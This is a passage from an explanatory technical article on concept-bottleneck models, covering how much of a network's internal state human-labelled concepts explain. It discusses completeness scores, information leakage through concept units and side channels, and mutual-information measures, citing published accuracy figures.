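# How much of a concept-bottleneck model's internal state human-labelled concepts can explain

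## Concept-bottleneck models and where unlabelled content can sit

A concept-bottleneck model is a neural network that first scores the input on a list of properties that people have names for, such as "has black wings" or "has a hooked beak", and then computes its answer from those scores. A concept is one such property paired with the variable inside the network that stands for it, and the concept layer holds these variables. This design is useful because someone who doubts an answer can read the scores, see how each one affected the answer, and overwrite any that look wrong.

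Researchers had built early versions of concept-bottleneck models for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary networks, which go straight from pixels to answer, then overtook them in accuracy. The present line of work goes back to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which gave a simple method for giving almost any network a concept layer. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 works, two from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% of them deal only with images, and nearly all classify inputs rather than generate anything. Few deal with text, so most of what researchers know about concept layers comes from image classifiers.

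Even when every unit in a layer has a name, how much of the network's computation the names explain depends on what else the units encode, what information bypasses them, and what one chooses to measure.

### The bird classifier

The standard example is a collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for wing colour, beak shape and so on. These attributes are labelled concepts, meaning that they have names before training starts and the network learns them from labels. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings".

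Each photograph *x* has 112 labels *c* and a species *y*. An encoder *g* turns the photograph into 112 concept scores, and a predictor *f* turns those scores into a species, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). For *g*, Koh and colleagues adapted an existing image network, Inception-v3. For *f*, they used a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. Linear predictors are still by far the most popular choice, according to Knab and colleagues, because anyone can read the weights.

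Training uses two losses, that is, two measures of error to push down. The concept loss *L_C* compares each concept score with its label. The task loss *L_Y* compares the predicted species with the true one. There are three ways of combining them:

- Independent training fits *g* to the concept labels and, separately, fits *f* to predict the species from the true labels *c*. The two parts meet only at test time, when *f* has to work from the imperfect output of *g*.
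- Sequential training fits *g* in the same way and then fits *f* to the scores that *g* actually produces, so *f* can adapt to the errors of *g*.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising *L_Y* + λ Σ *L_C*, where the sum runs over the concepts and the number λ sets how much the concept labels count.

The joint model becomes an ordinary network trained without concept labels as λ goes to zero, and approaches the sequential model as λ goes to infinity. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for the bird data.

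The choice of training method affects what the concept scores contain. In the 2020 results, the independent model got 24.0% of species wrong, the sequential model 24.3%, the joint model 19.9%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. Average concept error was similar across the three bottleneck models (3.4%, 3.4% and 3.1%), so joint training closed most of the gap to the ordinary network without making the concepts much more accurate. Any extra information about species that the joint model used had to pass through the same 112 units. Some of it may have come from slightly better concept detection and some may have been information that no label describes, but concept error is not enough to distinguish the two.

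### Hidden states, logits, and hard and soft concepts

A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a piece of a word). A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible output before it turns scores into probabilities. Many networks compute their logits with a linear output head, a last layer that only takes weighted sums. In the notation of Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which describes the 8-billion-parameter language model Steerling-8B, *h* is the last hidden state, *W_y* is the list of weights for output token *y*, and the logit is their product:

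ℓ_y = *h* · *W_y*

If *h* = *a* + *b*, then ℓ_y is exactly *a* · *W_y* + *b* · *W_y*, so we can calculate how much of the logit came from *a*. This works only for the linear step. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network as the predictor for their other task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, and its output can't be split cleanly in this way.

Concepts also have logits. In the bird model, *g* produces a real number for each attribute, and the sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ), converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A concept activation is hard if it can only be yes or no, and soft if it is graded. The independent bird model fits its predictor to hard labels, while the sequential and joint models feed the predictor the raw concept logits, which are soft. Most models in the survey by Knab and colleagues use soft activations.

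Soft activations make editing awkward. A user who sees that the wings are black wants to set the concept to "yes", but no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" and the 5th for "no". They also trained a joint model whose predictor took probabilities as input instead of logits. Edits worked better in this model, but species error before any editing rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that squeezing the logits into probabilities made the network harder to optimise.

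### Inside the labelled units, beside them, and before them

The design assumes that once the concepts are known, the input holds no further information about the answer, which Knab and colleagues state as a conditional independence. This may be nearly true for 112 attributes and 200 species, but for most tasks nobody has a complete list of concepts. Using the missing information still lowers the task loss, so the network tends to learn to pass it through any route the design leaves open.

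One way unlabelled content can reach the predictor is through the labelled units themselves. The concept loss rewards a unit for making its concept predictable but does little to penalise any extra information the unit carries. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) make this their central complaint in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, noting that in the worst case a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective. Suppose the "black wings" unit gives crows a logit of 4.6 and blackbirds 3.1. Both logits correctly indicate black wings with high confidence. The concept loss differs by only about 0.03 between them, and weighting it by a λ of 0.01 shrinks that to about 0.0003, so the labels do almost nothing to close the gap. The predictor, however, can use the gap to tell crows from blackbirds. Such surplus information is called leakage.

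Almudévar and colleagues describe a 2022 variant that rounds every activation to yes or no before passing it to the predictor. This prevents that particular form of leakage, but leakage is still possible in principle. The 112 yes-or-no values can form 2^112 patterns, far more than are needed to distinguish 200 species, so the patterns can still carry information that the concept names don't describe.

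Unlabelled content can also run beside the labelled units in a side channel, a path from input to output that bypasses them. Koh and colleagues suggested this in 2020 as a remedy for an incomplete concept list, but noted that the side channel may carry information about the concept a user is trying to edit, so the edit may not take full effect. Their multitask network is the extreme case, because it predicted bird attributes but did not use those predictions to identify the species. It had the lowest species error of all the models they compared, 16.2%, but overwriting its attribute predictions would not have changed its species predictions. Steerling-8B has two such paths by design, one for discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels, and one for the remainder that neither labelled nor discovered concepts reproduce.

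The layers that compute the concepts, *g*, would still be an unlabelled deep network even if every concept unit encoded only its concept and the model had no side channel. Knab and colleagues call this "selective interpretability", meaning that the reasoning can be inspected from the concept layer onwards, however complex the processing before it. Guide Labs makes the same distinction for Steerling-8B, whose concept module accounts for 4% of the parameters, and does not guarantee that every neuron or attention head can be interpreted.

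Because the bird labels were set by majority vote, a photograph in which the wings are out of sight still has a label for wing colour. The encoder can match that label only by using something else in the picture, perhaps the beak or the background. In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested the effect of the background by cutting the birds out of their photographs, pasting each species onto its own type of scenery for training, and shuffling the pairing for the test. Concept error was about 7%, roughly double the figure for ordinary photographs. Species error was 48.2% in the joint model and 62.7% in an ordinary network. The comparison with ordinary photographs is loose because the training pictures also differed, but it suggests that scenery affected the scores for concepts such as "black wings".

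A more direct check is to trace each concept score back to the pixels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) did this on the same bird and knee datasets using Integrated Gradients, a method that tracks how a score changes as the input moves from a neutral baseline to the actual image and attributes part of that change to each pixel. Knab and colleagues found that many papers compare concept activations with labels, but fewer examine whether the activations respond to the intended concept.

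### Four quantities that get called the share explained

When researchers report that concepts explain some percentage of a model, they may mean any of four measurements.

*Task accuracy recovered.* Here one gives a predictor nothing but the concepts and checks how well it does. The completeness score puts this on a scale from chance to the full model:

(accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of full model − chance)

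If we take the 2020 bird figures, set chance at 0.5% and use the ordinary network as the full model, the independent bottleneck scores about 92% and the joint one about 97%. The joint figure also includes the effect of any unlabelled information in the soft concept scores, so it doesn't necessarily show that the labelled concepts explain more.

*Hidden-state variance reconstructed.* One builds an approximation *ĥ* of the hidden state from the concepts and asks how much of the variation across inputs it captures:

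1 − Σ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / Σ‖*h* − mean(*h*)‖²

This measure is commonly used to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained after the main model is finished to rebuild its hidden states from a few active features at a time. It weights every direction in the hidden state by its size, whether or not later layers use it. Guide Labs likewise object that a sparse autoencoder's feature can help rebuild a hidden state without having any causal role in the prediction.

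With a linear output head, one can measure how much of the output score comes from concepts by splitting a logit into the part that comes from concepts and the part that comes from everything else. Guide Labs' concept contribution is a share of this kind, which adds up the absolute values of the parts and counts labelled and discovered concepts together. This share can differ greatly from the share of variance explained. For example, if a hidden state has entries 10 and 1 and the output weights are 0 and 5, concepts that reproduce only the first entry capture 100/101 of the hidden state's squared length but none of the logit.

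One can test how a part affects a model's behaviour by deleting or overwriting it, running the model again and recording how the output changes. Koh and colleagues' edits to bird concepts are a test of this kind. Such tests can detect concepts that are readable but don't affect the output, like the attributes in the multitask network, which have no effect on the predicted species. The result depends on what replaces the deleted part. Guide Labs argue that if the replacement is unlike anything in the training data, the test measures how the network extrapolates rather than what the part was doing.

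The four figures can differ for the same model because part of its internal state can be large without affecting the output, or affect the output without being needed for a correct answer.

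## Task accuracy recovered from labelled concepts alone

Task accuracy is the easiest of these quantities to measure. Measuring it requires a trained model, a set of concepts and test data with correct answers. Papers that never mention completeness often contain all the figures needed to calculate it.

### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the completeness score for networks that have no concept layer. They split a trained network at some layer. The front part turns the input into a hidden state *h*, and the back part *B* turns *h* into an answer. A concept is a direction in the space of hidden states, and an input scores highly on the concept if its hidden state points that way. The test keeps only the list of concept scores, *s*, and discards *h*. A decoder *D* then turns *s* into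 an input for *B*, which stays unchanged. The completeness score is the accuracy of *B*(*D*(*s*)) with the best possible decoder, divided by the accuracy of *B*(*h*), after subtracting chance accuracy from both.

Suppose accuracy on a ten-class task is 90% for the full model, 74% using the concepts alone, and 10% for guessing. The score is (74 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 80%. The correction for chance matters most when there are few classes. With two classes, guessing gets 50%, so the same 90% and 74% give a score of (74 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 60%.

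Nobody can search all possible decoders, so in practice the score depends on the one a researcher trains. Yeh and colleagues used a small network with 500 hidden units. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out that training this network can take a long time. A badly trained decoder lowers the score even if the concepts are fine. A strong decoder may inflate it by combining the concept scores in ways that a person reading them would never guess.

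Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, not of each concept in it. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers "yes" if an odd number of concepts is present, with each concept present half of the time. Knowing whether each concept but one is present allows only a guess, so the completeness score is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 100%. To divide the credit, they average how much each concept adds to the score over every possible order of adding the concepts. In this example, each of the *m* concepts gets 1/*m* of the credit.

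In a network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, Yeh and colleagues discovered four concepts with a completeness score of 97%. Some of these concepts are easy to recognise. Words like "worst" and "awful" are typical of one, and "excellent" and "perfect" of another. A third is harder to identify, as it mostly picked out passages with words like "movies", "see" and "good". When the researchers added typical passages to the ends of other reviews, the network's average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 for the "worst" concept and rose to 0.678 for the "excellent" one, so these concepts do affect its output. But the completeness score would have been just as high if none of the four had made sense to anyone. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that a high score with incoherent concepts may be a sign that the network relies on something hard to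 explain.

The score also counts how many answers are correct, not how many match the model's. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can give different answers on up to 20% of inputs. Even a score of 100% therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts reproduce the model's answer on any particular input.

### Fitting a concept layer to a finished network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) ran a similar comparison in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, with a method that also produces a usable model. They start with a trained network and keep its weights fixed. For each concept, they run 50 images that show it and 50 that don't through the network, then fit a linear boundary between the two groups of hidden states. The concept direction *c_i* is perpendicular to this boundary. The images can come from a different dataset, so nobody needs to label the original training images.

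Every input then gets one score per concept, which measures how far its hidden state extends in that direction:

*s_i* = (*h* · *c_i*) / ‖*c_i*‖²

A linear classifier learns to predict the answer from these scores. A penalty on its weights pushes most of them to zero, so each class depends on few enough concepts for a person to read through.

The last step is optional. Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze the concept directions and the classifier, and train a second linear predictor on the whole hidden state. The model adds the two outputs together:

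logits = *W s* + *b* + *R h* + *b*′

Here *W* and *b* belong to the concept classifier, and *R* and *b*′ to the second predictor. The concept classifier is trained first and has already learned what it can, so the second predictor can only lower the loss by correcting the errors that remain. If both had been trained at once, the second predictor could have learned to make predictions that the concepts were able to make on their own. Removing the second predictor gives back exactly the concept-only model.

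The second predictor fits the remaining prediction error. Its input is the whole hidden state *h*, including the part that lies along the concept directions, not only the part outside them.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on six datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object, and CUB is the bird collection. For COCO-Stuff, the task is to identify which of 20 objects appear in a scene. For HAM10000 and ISIC, it is to predict whether a skin lesion is malignant. The completeness column in the table shows their published figures after the correction for chance.

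| Dataset | Original | Concepts only | Concepts plus remainder | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 74% |
| CUB (accuracy) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 96% |
| COCO-Stuff (mean average precision) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 | – |
| HAM10000 (AUROC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 | 97% |
| ISIC (AUROC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 | 74% |

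AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so guessing would score 0.5 on average. The chance level for mean average precision depends on how common each object is, so COCO-Stuff has no completeness score.

For CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, the "original" is a linear classifier on the hidden state *h*. The first two columns therefore show the accuracy of two linear classifiers, one that uses all of *h* and one that uses only the concept scores. The gap between them is the accuracy lost because the concept scores lack some of the task-relevant information in *h*, plus any accuracy lost to the penalty on the weights.

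Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that eight dermatological concepts are enough to match the original model on both skin datasets. This seems fair for HAM10000 but generous for ISIC, where using only the concepts loses about a quarter of the above-chance performance. They describe a loss of about the same size on CIFAR-100 as a shortfall. Adding the remainder recovers most of the gap in every dataset, although the ISIC figure has a standard error of 0.056 and could easily be off by more than half the gap.

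Better concept lists also raised accuracy. Concepts can be defined with words instead of example pictures by using CLIP, a pair of networks that places images and text in the same space, so that the word "stripes" already has a direction. Replacing the 170 picture-based concepts with 527 words raised concept-only accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0% to 60.0%. On CIFAR-10, 206 words raised it from 77.7% to 83.3%. The lists differ in both size and content, so it is unclear which mattered more.

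Adding the remainder takes away some of the control that concepts are supposed to give. On CIFAR, it mostly changed answers when the concept classifier had low confidence, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that these changes fixed mistakes. They also built ten tests in which a class appeared with a misleading object in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. For example, tables always appeared with a dog in training. Setting the misleading concept's weight to zero and scaling up the other weights raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0% in the concept-only model, but only from 65.7% to 71.3% with the remainder attached. The remainder probably still held information about the misleading object, a problem with side channels that Koh and colleagues had anticipated.

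Completeness can also exceed 100%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained an ordinary concept-bottleneck model on the same frozen bird network, with all 112 labels for every training picture. It reached 62.9% accuracy against the network's own 61.2%, a completeness of about 103%, presumably because the concept labels added information that the species labels lacked. Feng et al. (2025), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, also report that their method, in which a language model keeps proposing new concepts, beats black-box models in certain settings. Completeness is a ratio of two accuracies, so it only loosely represents a share of what is inside the original model.

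### Closing the gap with more concepts

A remainder restores accuracy without explaining where the accuracy came from. Shang, Zhou and colleagues tried to turn the remainder into named concepts in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). Their model, Res-CBM, starts with a list of common nouns and adjectives, each with a CLIP direction, and adds unnamed directions trained to correct the errors of the named ones. It then converts the unnamed directions one at a time until none are left. Each one moves to the named list, and an extra loss term pulls it towards the closest words in a larger vocabulary (five in the standard setting), while the other unnamed directions continue to correct the remaining errors.

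For example, the new concept "nectar" helped to tell honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough" helped to tell hawthorns from peaches. But the loss only rewards a direction for being close to several words at once, so the direction labelled "nectar" may still contain other information that helps the classifier.

Shang and colleagues report that average accuracy on six datasets with human attribute labels rose from 58.1% before the conversion to 70.1% after it, compared with 77.1% for a linear classifier on the full hidden state. On the bird dataset, it rose only from 59.9% to 62.4%, still below the 65.1% of a bottleneck trained on the human labels. They suspect that common words don't capture the subtle differences between similar species well. If they are right, the vocabulary limits accuracy here, and a better search through it would not help much.

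Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, took a related approach to text classifiers such as BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. In their method, CT-CBM, a larger language model (Gemma-2-9B) lists topics for every training text, a clustering algorithm groups similar topics, and Gemma names the groups. These names are the labelled concepts. CT-CBM adds them to the concept layer in order of estimated importance, and at each stage it also trains a linear remainder alongside. It then calculates how much of each class's logit comes from the remainder:

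*I* = |*r*| / (|*r*| + Σ |*a_j s_j*|)

Here *r* is the remainder's contribution, and *a_j s_j* is concept *j*'s contribution, its weight times its activation. CT-CBM averages *I* over classes and texts, stops adding concepts when this average no longer falls, and removes the remainder.

This formula favours the concepts. Contributions of +3 and −3 from two concepts count as 6, but the same contributions from two parts of the remainder cancel inside *r* and count as 0. The stopping rule is also weaker than the word "complete" in the method's name suggests, because the average can stop falling while it is still well above zero. The remaining candidates then don't help, but something is still missing.

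In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) present UCBM, an unsupervised model that does not use named concepts. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation to find directions whose weighted sums approximate an image classifier's hidden states, and treats these directions as concepts. For each input, UCBM measures how closely the hidden state aligns with each direction, subtracts a learned threshold for that concept, and sets negative values to zero, so only a few concepts remain active. A linear classifier then predicts the class from those concepts.

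A model such as UCBM recovers accuracy from discovered concepts rather than labelled ones, so someone still has to work out what each concept means. Schrodi and colleagues checked a few by erasing parts of pictures. When they removed the saw blade from a photograph of a chainsaw, the similarity to concept number 1985 fell sharply. This is encouraging, but they checked only a few concepts, and UCBM's ImageNet version has 3,000.

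The next table compares the concept-only accuracy of all three methods with the accuracy of the unrestricted model. The CT-CBM rows are for BERT, with concepts ranked by how strongly they influence its predictions.

| Dataset | Method | Concepts | Unrestricted model | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Res-CBM | 247 | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Res-CBM | 387 | 70.0% | 67.9% |
| AG News | CT-CBM | 11 | 91.0% | 90.6% |
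| DBpedia | CT-CBM | 10 | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Medical Abstracts | CT-CBM | 13 | 62.7% | 57.5% |
| Movie Genre | CT-CBM | 11 | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| ImageNet | UCBM | 3,000 | 80.9% | 79.0% |
| CUB | UCBM | 200 | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Places-365 | UCBM | 1,825 | 53.7% | 50.9% |

Most of the gaps are under three percentage points. The exception is Medical Abstracts, the hardest of the text tasks, where using the concepts lowers accuracy by 5.2 points. On ImageNet, UCBM uses an average of only 21 concepts per picture, but these differ between pictures, so understanding the whole classifier may still require learning thousands. Turning off the selection, along with a related training step that randomly drops concepts, raises ImageNet accuracy to 79.6%, so keeping explanations short lowers accuracy only slightly here.

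Researchers can also narrow the gap without adding concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses an opaque network as a teacher for the step from concepts to answer, and keeps every unit in the bottleneck interpretable. *AnyBottle* (2026) also uses a teacher, but to choose concepts. It draws candidates from a sparse autoencoder and keeps only those needed to match the teacher's behaviour.

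### What the score depends on

Completeness scores from different papers are hard to compare because each is a model's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a different original network. On the bird data, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' concept-only model has a completeness of 96% and an accuracy of 58.8%. Res-CBM has a lower completeness, 86%, but a higher accuracy, 62.4%, because it started from a more accurate network. UCBM has a completeness of 97% and an accuracy of 74.6%. The completeness scores therefore don't show which concepts describe birds best.

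The number of concepts needed to recover full accuracy depends on the task. If a model has a hidden state with 1,000 entries and a linear output head for ten classes, its ten logits depend on at most ten directions in the hidden state. Ten concepts that cover those directions therefore recover 100% of the accuracy, regardless of what the other 990 encode. Even fewer are needed if the concepts are strictly yes or no. Shang and colleagues note that about log₂ *n* such concepts are enough to tell *n* classes apart, which comes to 4 for ten classes and 8 for 200 bird species.

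The CIFAR results show the same effect in practice. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the same CLIP network and the same 170 concepts for both datasets, and completeness was 86% with ten classes but 74% with a hundred. The concepts described the hidden state equally well in both cases, but the harder task needed more of the information they left out. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so near-perfect scores on small classification tasks are weak evidence about how much of its hidden state a concept list would cover.

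Reconstructing the hidden state is a stricter test than recovering the outputs. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proves that when the hidden state can be closely reconstructed from the concepts, so can the outputs, provided that small changes in the hidden state can't cause large changes in the output. The ten-direction example shows that concepts can recover the outputs without closely reconstructing the hidden state, so a high completeness score doesn't establish how much of the variance they reconstruct.

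Completeness measures whether the concepts would be enough for the task, not whether the model uses them. If a model has a complete set of concepts and a side channel that duplicates some of their information, the concepts alone would recover full accuracy even if the model took most of its answers from the side channel. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) makes this objection, arguing that completeness captures the information a side channel adds to the concepts but not how heavily the model relies on the side channel. A comparison with the model's own accuracy catches only some of these cases. The "bypass gap" in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), which is the model's accuracy minus that of a new linear classifier trained on its concept scores, would also be zero if the side channel only repeated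 what the concepts contain.

Finally, the score doesn't test whether concept activations mean what their labels say. Shang and colleagues point out that if a model has at least as many independent concept directions as its hidden state has entries, the step from hidden state to concept scores is reversible, and a linear classifier need not lose any accuracy. This holds whatever the directions mean, so a large enough set of meaningless directions could also match the original network's accuracy. This is a concern for UCBM on ImageNet, where the underlying network's last hidden state has 2,048 entries and the model has 3,000 concepts, although the selection step limits how many can be active at once.

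Small concept sets can also carry information that their labels don't describe. CT-CBM classified 99.3% of DBpedia texts correctly using ten concepts that it detected with an F1 score of only 61% (F1 combines the share of true cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right). In one news classifier that Bhan and colleagues examined, the word "internet" helped activate a concept named "Financial terms related to money", which counted towards "Science and Technology". *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a clearer case, a model trained with two of the three concepts that determined the answer. Those two could support an accuracy of about 83% at most, but the model did much better.

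## Unlabelled information carried inside labelled concepts

If a concept-bottleneck model without a side channel predicts its target more accurately than the concept labels alone would allow, the difference must come from leakage, which is information in the concept units beyond the concepts they are named for.

Suppose a dataset has the same number of photographs of each of two winged species, and the "has wings" unit always reads 0.81 for one species and 0.93 for the other. Rounding the readings to yes or no turns both into "yes", which removes the information about species. The unrounded reading identifies the species every time, so it gives one bit of information, the amount needed to distinguish two equally likely options. Real readings vary between photographs and overlap between species, so a real unit would usually give less.

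Leakage can also be spread across units. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which are true of both cats and dogs. If the encoder scores "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, the predictor can tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores, even if neither score looks odd on its own.

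### The first experiments

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues looked for leakage in models that graded arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays. They narrowed each model's bottleneck from ten medical concepts to one, then compared the model with an "oracle", a predictor that receives the true value of that concept. One concept gives limited information about the grade, so a model that beats the oracle by a wide margin must be using other information.

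The oracle's typical error (root mean square) was between 0.59 and 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept. The jointly trained model's error was between 0.44 and 0.50, lower than the oracle's for all ten concepts. Adding the other nine concepts reduced the joint model's error only to 0.42, so one unit already carried nearly all the information the model needed. The independent and sequential models did about as well as the oracle. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only method that works as intended, because joint training rewards the encoder for putting extra information about the answer into the concept layer.

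Their figures also give a hint that this reward isn't the full explanation. The sequential model's encoder is trained without the grades, yet its error was equal to or slightly below the oracle's for every concept. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed the same thing more clearly with handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every 4 and 5 from the data, which made both labels "no" for every image. A predictor using the labels could only guess, with 50% accuracy, but the sequential model got 69%.

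Nothing in the encoder's training rewarded it for encoding odd and even here, but its two scores still varied from image to image. They roughly tracked the direction along which the images differ most, with correlations of about −0.7, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The predictor had learned to use variation that the encoder produced by accident. Leakage therefore requires only graded scores and a predictor trained on them, so it can occur even when the two parts of a model are trained separately.

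Missing concepts make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model with labels for only two of three concepts, on a task where the answer is "yes" if at least two of the three are true. The two labels determine the answer when they agree, but both answers are equally likely when they disagree, so the labels alone allow 75% accuracy. (The paper gives the maximum as about 83%, but a network that the researchers trained on the two true labels also got 75%.) The joint model got over 90% unless the researchers weighted the concept loss very heavily. Each of its two units also predicted the third, unlabelled concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

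Adding a free third unit for the missing concept did not reliably fix the problem. The free unit learned the concept in some runs but not in others (AUC 0.4 ± 0.4), and the two labelled units still predicted it with an AUC of nearly 0.7.

Margeloiu and colleagues traced the bird model's concept scores back to pixels. In both the independent and the joint model, the map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the maps for leg colour missed the legs. This is weaker evidence than the knee experiment. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that such maps may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, and *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that the finding depends on labels assigned to each species as a whole, so datasets that label each picture separately may give a different result.

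### Random concepts and limits on their number

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concepts that, unlike "is a 4", have no meaning. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values, and labelled each image by which side of each boundary it fell on. They then trained one predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using these yes-or-no labels, and another using the graded scores of an encoder trained on those labels.

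| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard concepts | Accuracy from soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working directly from the pixels got 99% accuracy. With chance at 50%, the 100 soft random concepts have a completeness score of 87%, so a score that high isn't evidence that the concepts mean anything.

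The hard column shows a separate problem. The predictor sees only the labels, so no unit carries extra information, yet 100 meaningless labels together still identify an image well enough to get 78%. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant concepts can pass unintended information through a hard bottleneck. Rounding does remove the leak when the labels carry no information about the answer, even in combination. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes artificial datasets built this way, on which a model with soft concepts still scored well but rounding lowered accuracy to about 50%.

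Both columns rise with the number of concepts, which suggests limiting how many a prediction may use. VLG-CBM, a method for image classifiers, does this through the "number of effective concepts", which is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the linear predictor. It compares models at a value of five. A short list of concepts is also easier to read. The limit can reduce accuracy only slightly, as it did for Schrodi and colleagues' model on ImageNet.

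Limiting the number of concepts limits how many units can leak, but not how much each one leaks. Five soft random concepts reached 80.6% accuracy on the digits, a completeness of 62%. In the knee experiment, one jointly trained concept was nearly as good as ten. A limit is probably most useful when the concept list is long and the encoder has not been trained on the task. It is weaker if the model can pick a different five concepts for each class from a list of thousands, instead of using the same five for every class, because the model then has far more room to find combinations that happen to work.

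### Measuring leakage in bits

Comparing accuracies shows that leakage exists but gives only a rough idea of how much. More recent work mostly measures it with mutual information, written *I*(*a*; *b*), which is the number of bits that knowing *a* tells you about *b*. Let *c* be the true concept labels, *ĉ* the model's concept activations and *y* the answer. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that *ĉ* gives about *y* when *c* is already known:

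*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

*H* is entropy, the remaining uncertainty, also in bits. In the example with the two winged species, *H*(*y* | *c*) is 1 because the label "has wings" leaves both species equally likely. *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*) is 0 because the reading identifies the species, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Nobody can compute these entropies exactly for real data. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates them by training two classifiers, one that predicts *y* from the labels alone and another that also receives the activations. Each classifier's average log loss on test data estimates the corresponding entropy, and the difference between the two losses estimates the leakage.

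The researchers tested the estimator on synthetic data in which they could set the amount of leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 features. Some features determined the true concepts, others influenced the simulated activations but not the true concepts, and both kinds influenced the answer. The estimates mostly fell as the researchers reduced the leakage, but they depended on the choice of classifier. Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) gave the most reliable results, while random forests often gave negative values, which are impossible for a true amount of information. This dependence is a weakness, since a poor second classifier will make a leaky model appear free of leakage. In a small follow-up with jointly trained bottleneck models, leakage fell as the weight on the concept loss rose, as expected. All of these tests used synthetic data, so how well the estimator works on photographs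 or text is still unknown.

Makonnen and colleagues also suggest dividing the result by *I*(*y*; *x* | *c*), where *x* is the input. This gives the fraction of the information missing from the labels that leaks through. This form of the measure seems the most useful for comparing models, because one bit of leakage is half of the missing information when the labels lack two bits but a tenth when they lack ten.

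*Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes another pair of measures, computed unit by unit. Concept-task leakage averages *I*(*ĉ_i*; *y*) − *I*(*c_i*; *y*) over concepts, and interconcept leakage averages *I*(*ĉ_i*; *ĉ_j*) − *I*(*c_i*; *c_j*) over pairs of concepts. An ordinary concept-bottleneck model scored 0.052 on the first and 0.012 on the second. Two designs that represent concepts with vectors or probability distributions instead of single numbers scored roughly twice as high or more on both. These figures come from a single training run for each model. The lowest scores, 0.002 and 0.000, came from an energy-based model that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts leak little because they have little effect on the answer, so a low leakage score is reassuring only for a model that uses its concepts.

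The two approaches miss different things. The chain rule for mutual information lets us rewrite the concept-task difference:

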